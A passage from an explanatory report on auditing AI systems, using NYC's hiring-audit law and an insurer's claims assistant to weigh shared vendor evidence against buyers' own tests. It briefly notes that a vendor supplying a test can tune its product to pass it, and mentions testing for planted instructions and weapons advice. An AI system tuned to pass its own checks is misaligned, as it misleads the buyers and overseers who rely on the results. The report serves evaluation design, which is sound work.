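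About 16% of the reports relied on test data rather than real applicants, which the law allows when there isn't enough real data, and in at least one case the scores came from a random-number generator. Missing information was a more common problem, with the race or sex of some applicants unknown in 83% of the audits. Most published ratios were above 0.8, but Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% could fall below it in the extreme worst case, where all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group. When they assumed that those applicants resembled the rest, the figure was 28%. An insurer would have the same difficulty with its fairness question, since it may not record claimants' race.

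Enforcement didn't make up for the weak audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective". *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city had found one. The city has since agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these audits and conducted the HireVue audits that Gerchick and colleagues suspected of sharing results.

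Under Local Law 144, an employer could comply without learning whether its own use of a tool was biased. The insurer could also fail to learn this if it attaches the lab's system card to its impact assessment and marks the fairness question as answered. If the insurer buys a finished claims tool, it should ask the vendor for results from the insurer's own account, with the version and settings used, as well as the figures pooled across customers. The contract should require the vendor to provide these, because the vendor may be the only one with the logs.

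### When buyers can share evidence

Vendors can reasonably object that thousands of customers shouldn't all repeat the same tests. Most customers would run them badly. A small insurer that spent a week trying to get weapons advice out of Astra, for example, would learn much less than the lab's specialists already know. Brundage and colleagues roughly price an AAL-2 audit at $1 million, which would come to $200 each if 5,000 customers shared it. Article 27 of the EU AI Act partly supports the vendors' argument. In similar cases, it lets a deployer rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, but the deployer must update anything that has changed.

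The experiments on transfer also support sharing evidence more than their most alarming numbers suggest. Two of Gringras's three scaffolds barely changed average safety, and the best models in *AIR-BENCH Live* did as well across all four languages as in English. An insurer that repeated every general safety test in its own set-up would probably spend most of its money confirming the lab's findings.

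Shared evidence works best for questions about things the lab controls and provides in the same form to every customer, such as the security of its servers, the model's ability to help with weapons, and the strength of a standard filter. One good audit could answer these questions for everyone, provided it covered the product on sale. Shared evidence works poorly for wrongly refused claims, careless handlers and staffing, because these can differ between two insurers using the same model.

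Planted instructions, privacy and fairness fall in between, and buyers could share the test for these instead of the result. A vendor or trade association could supply claim files and scoring rules, and each insurer could test its own assistant with them. The insurers could then pool their results to look for rare failures. If 20 insurers with similar set-ups each tested 300 different claims and none failed, the upper bound on the average failure rate would fall from 1% to 0.05%. They would still need to compare their individual results, as the example of the ten employers shows. Each insurer should also add some files of its own, since a vendor that supplies the test can tune its product to pass it.
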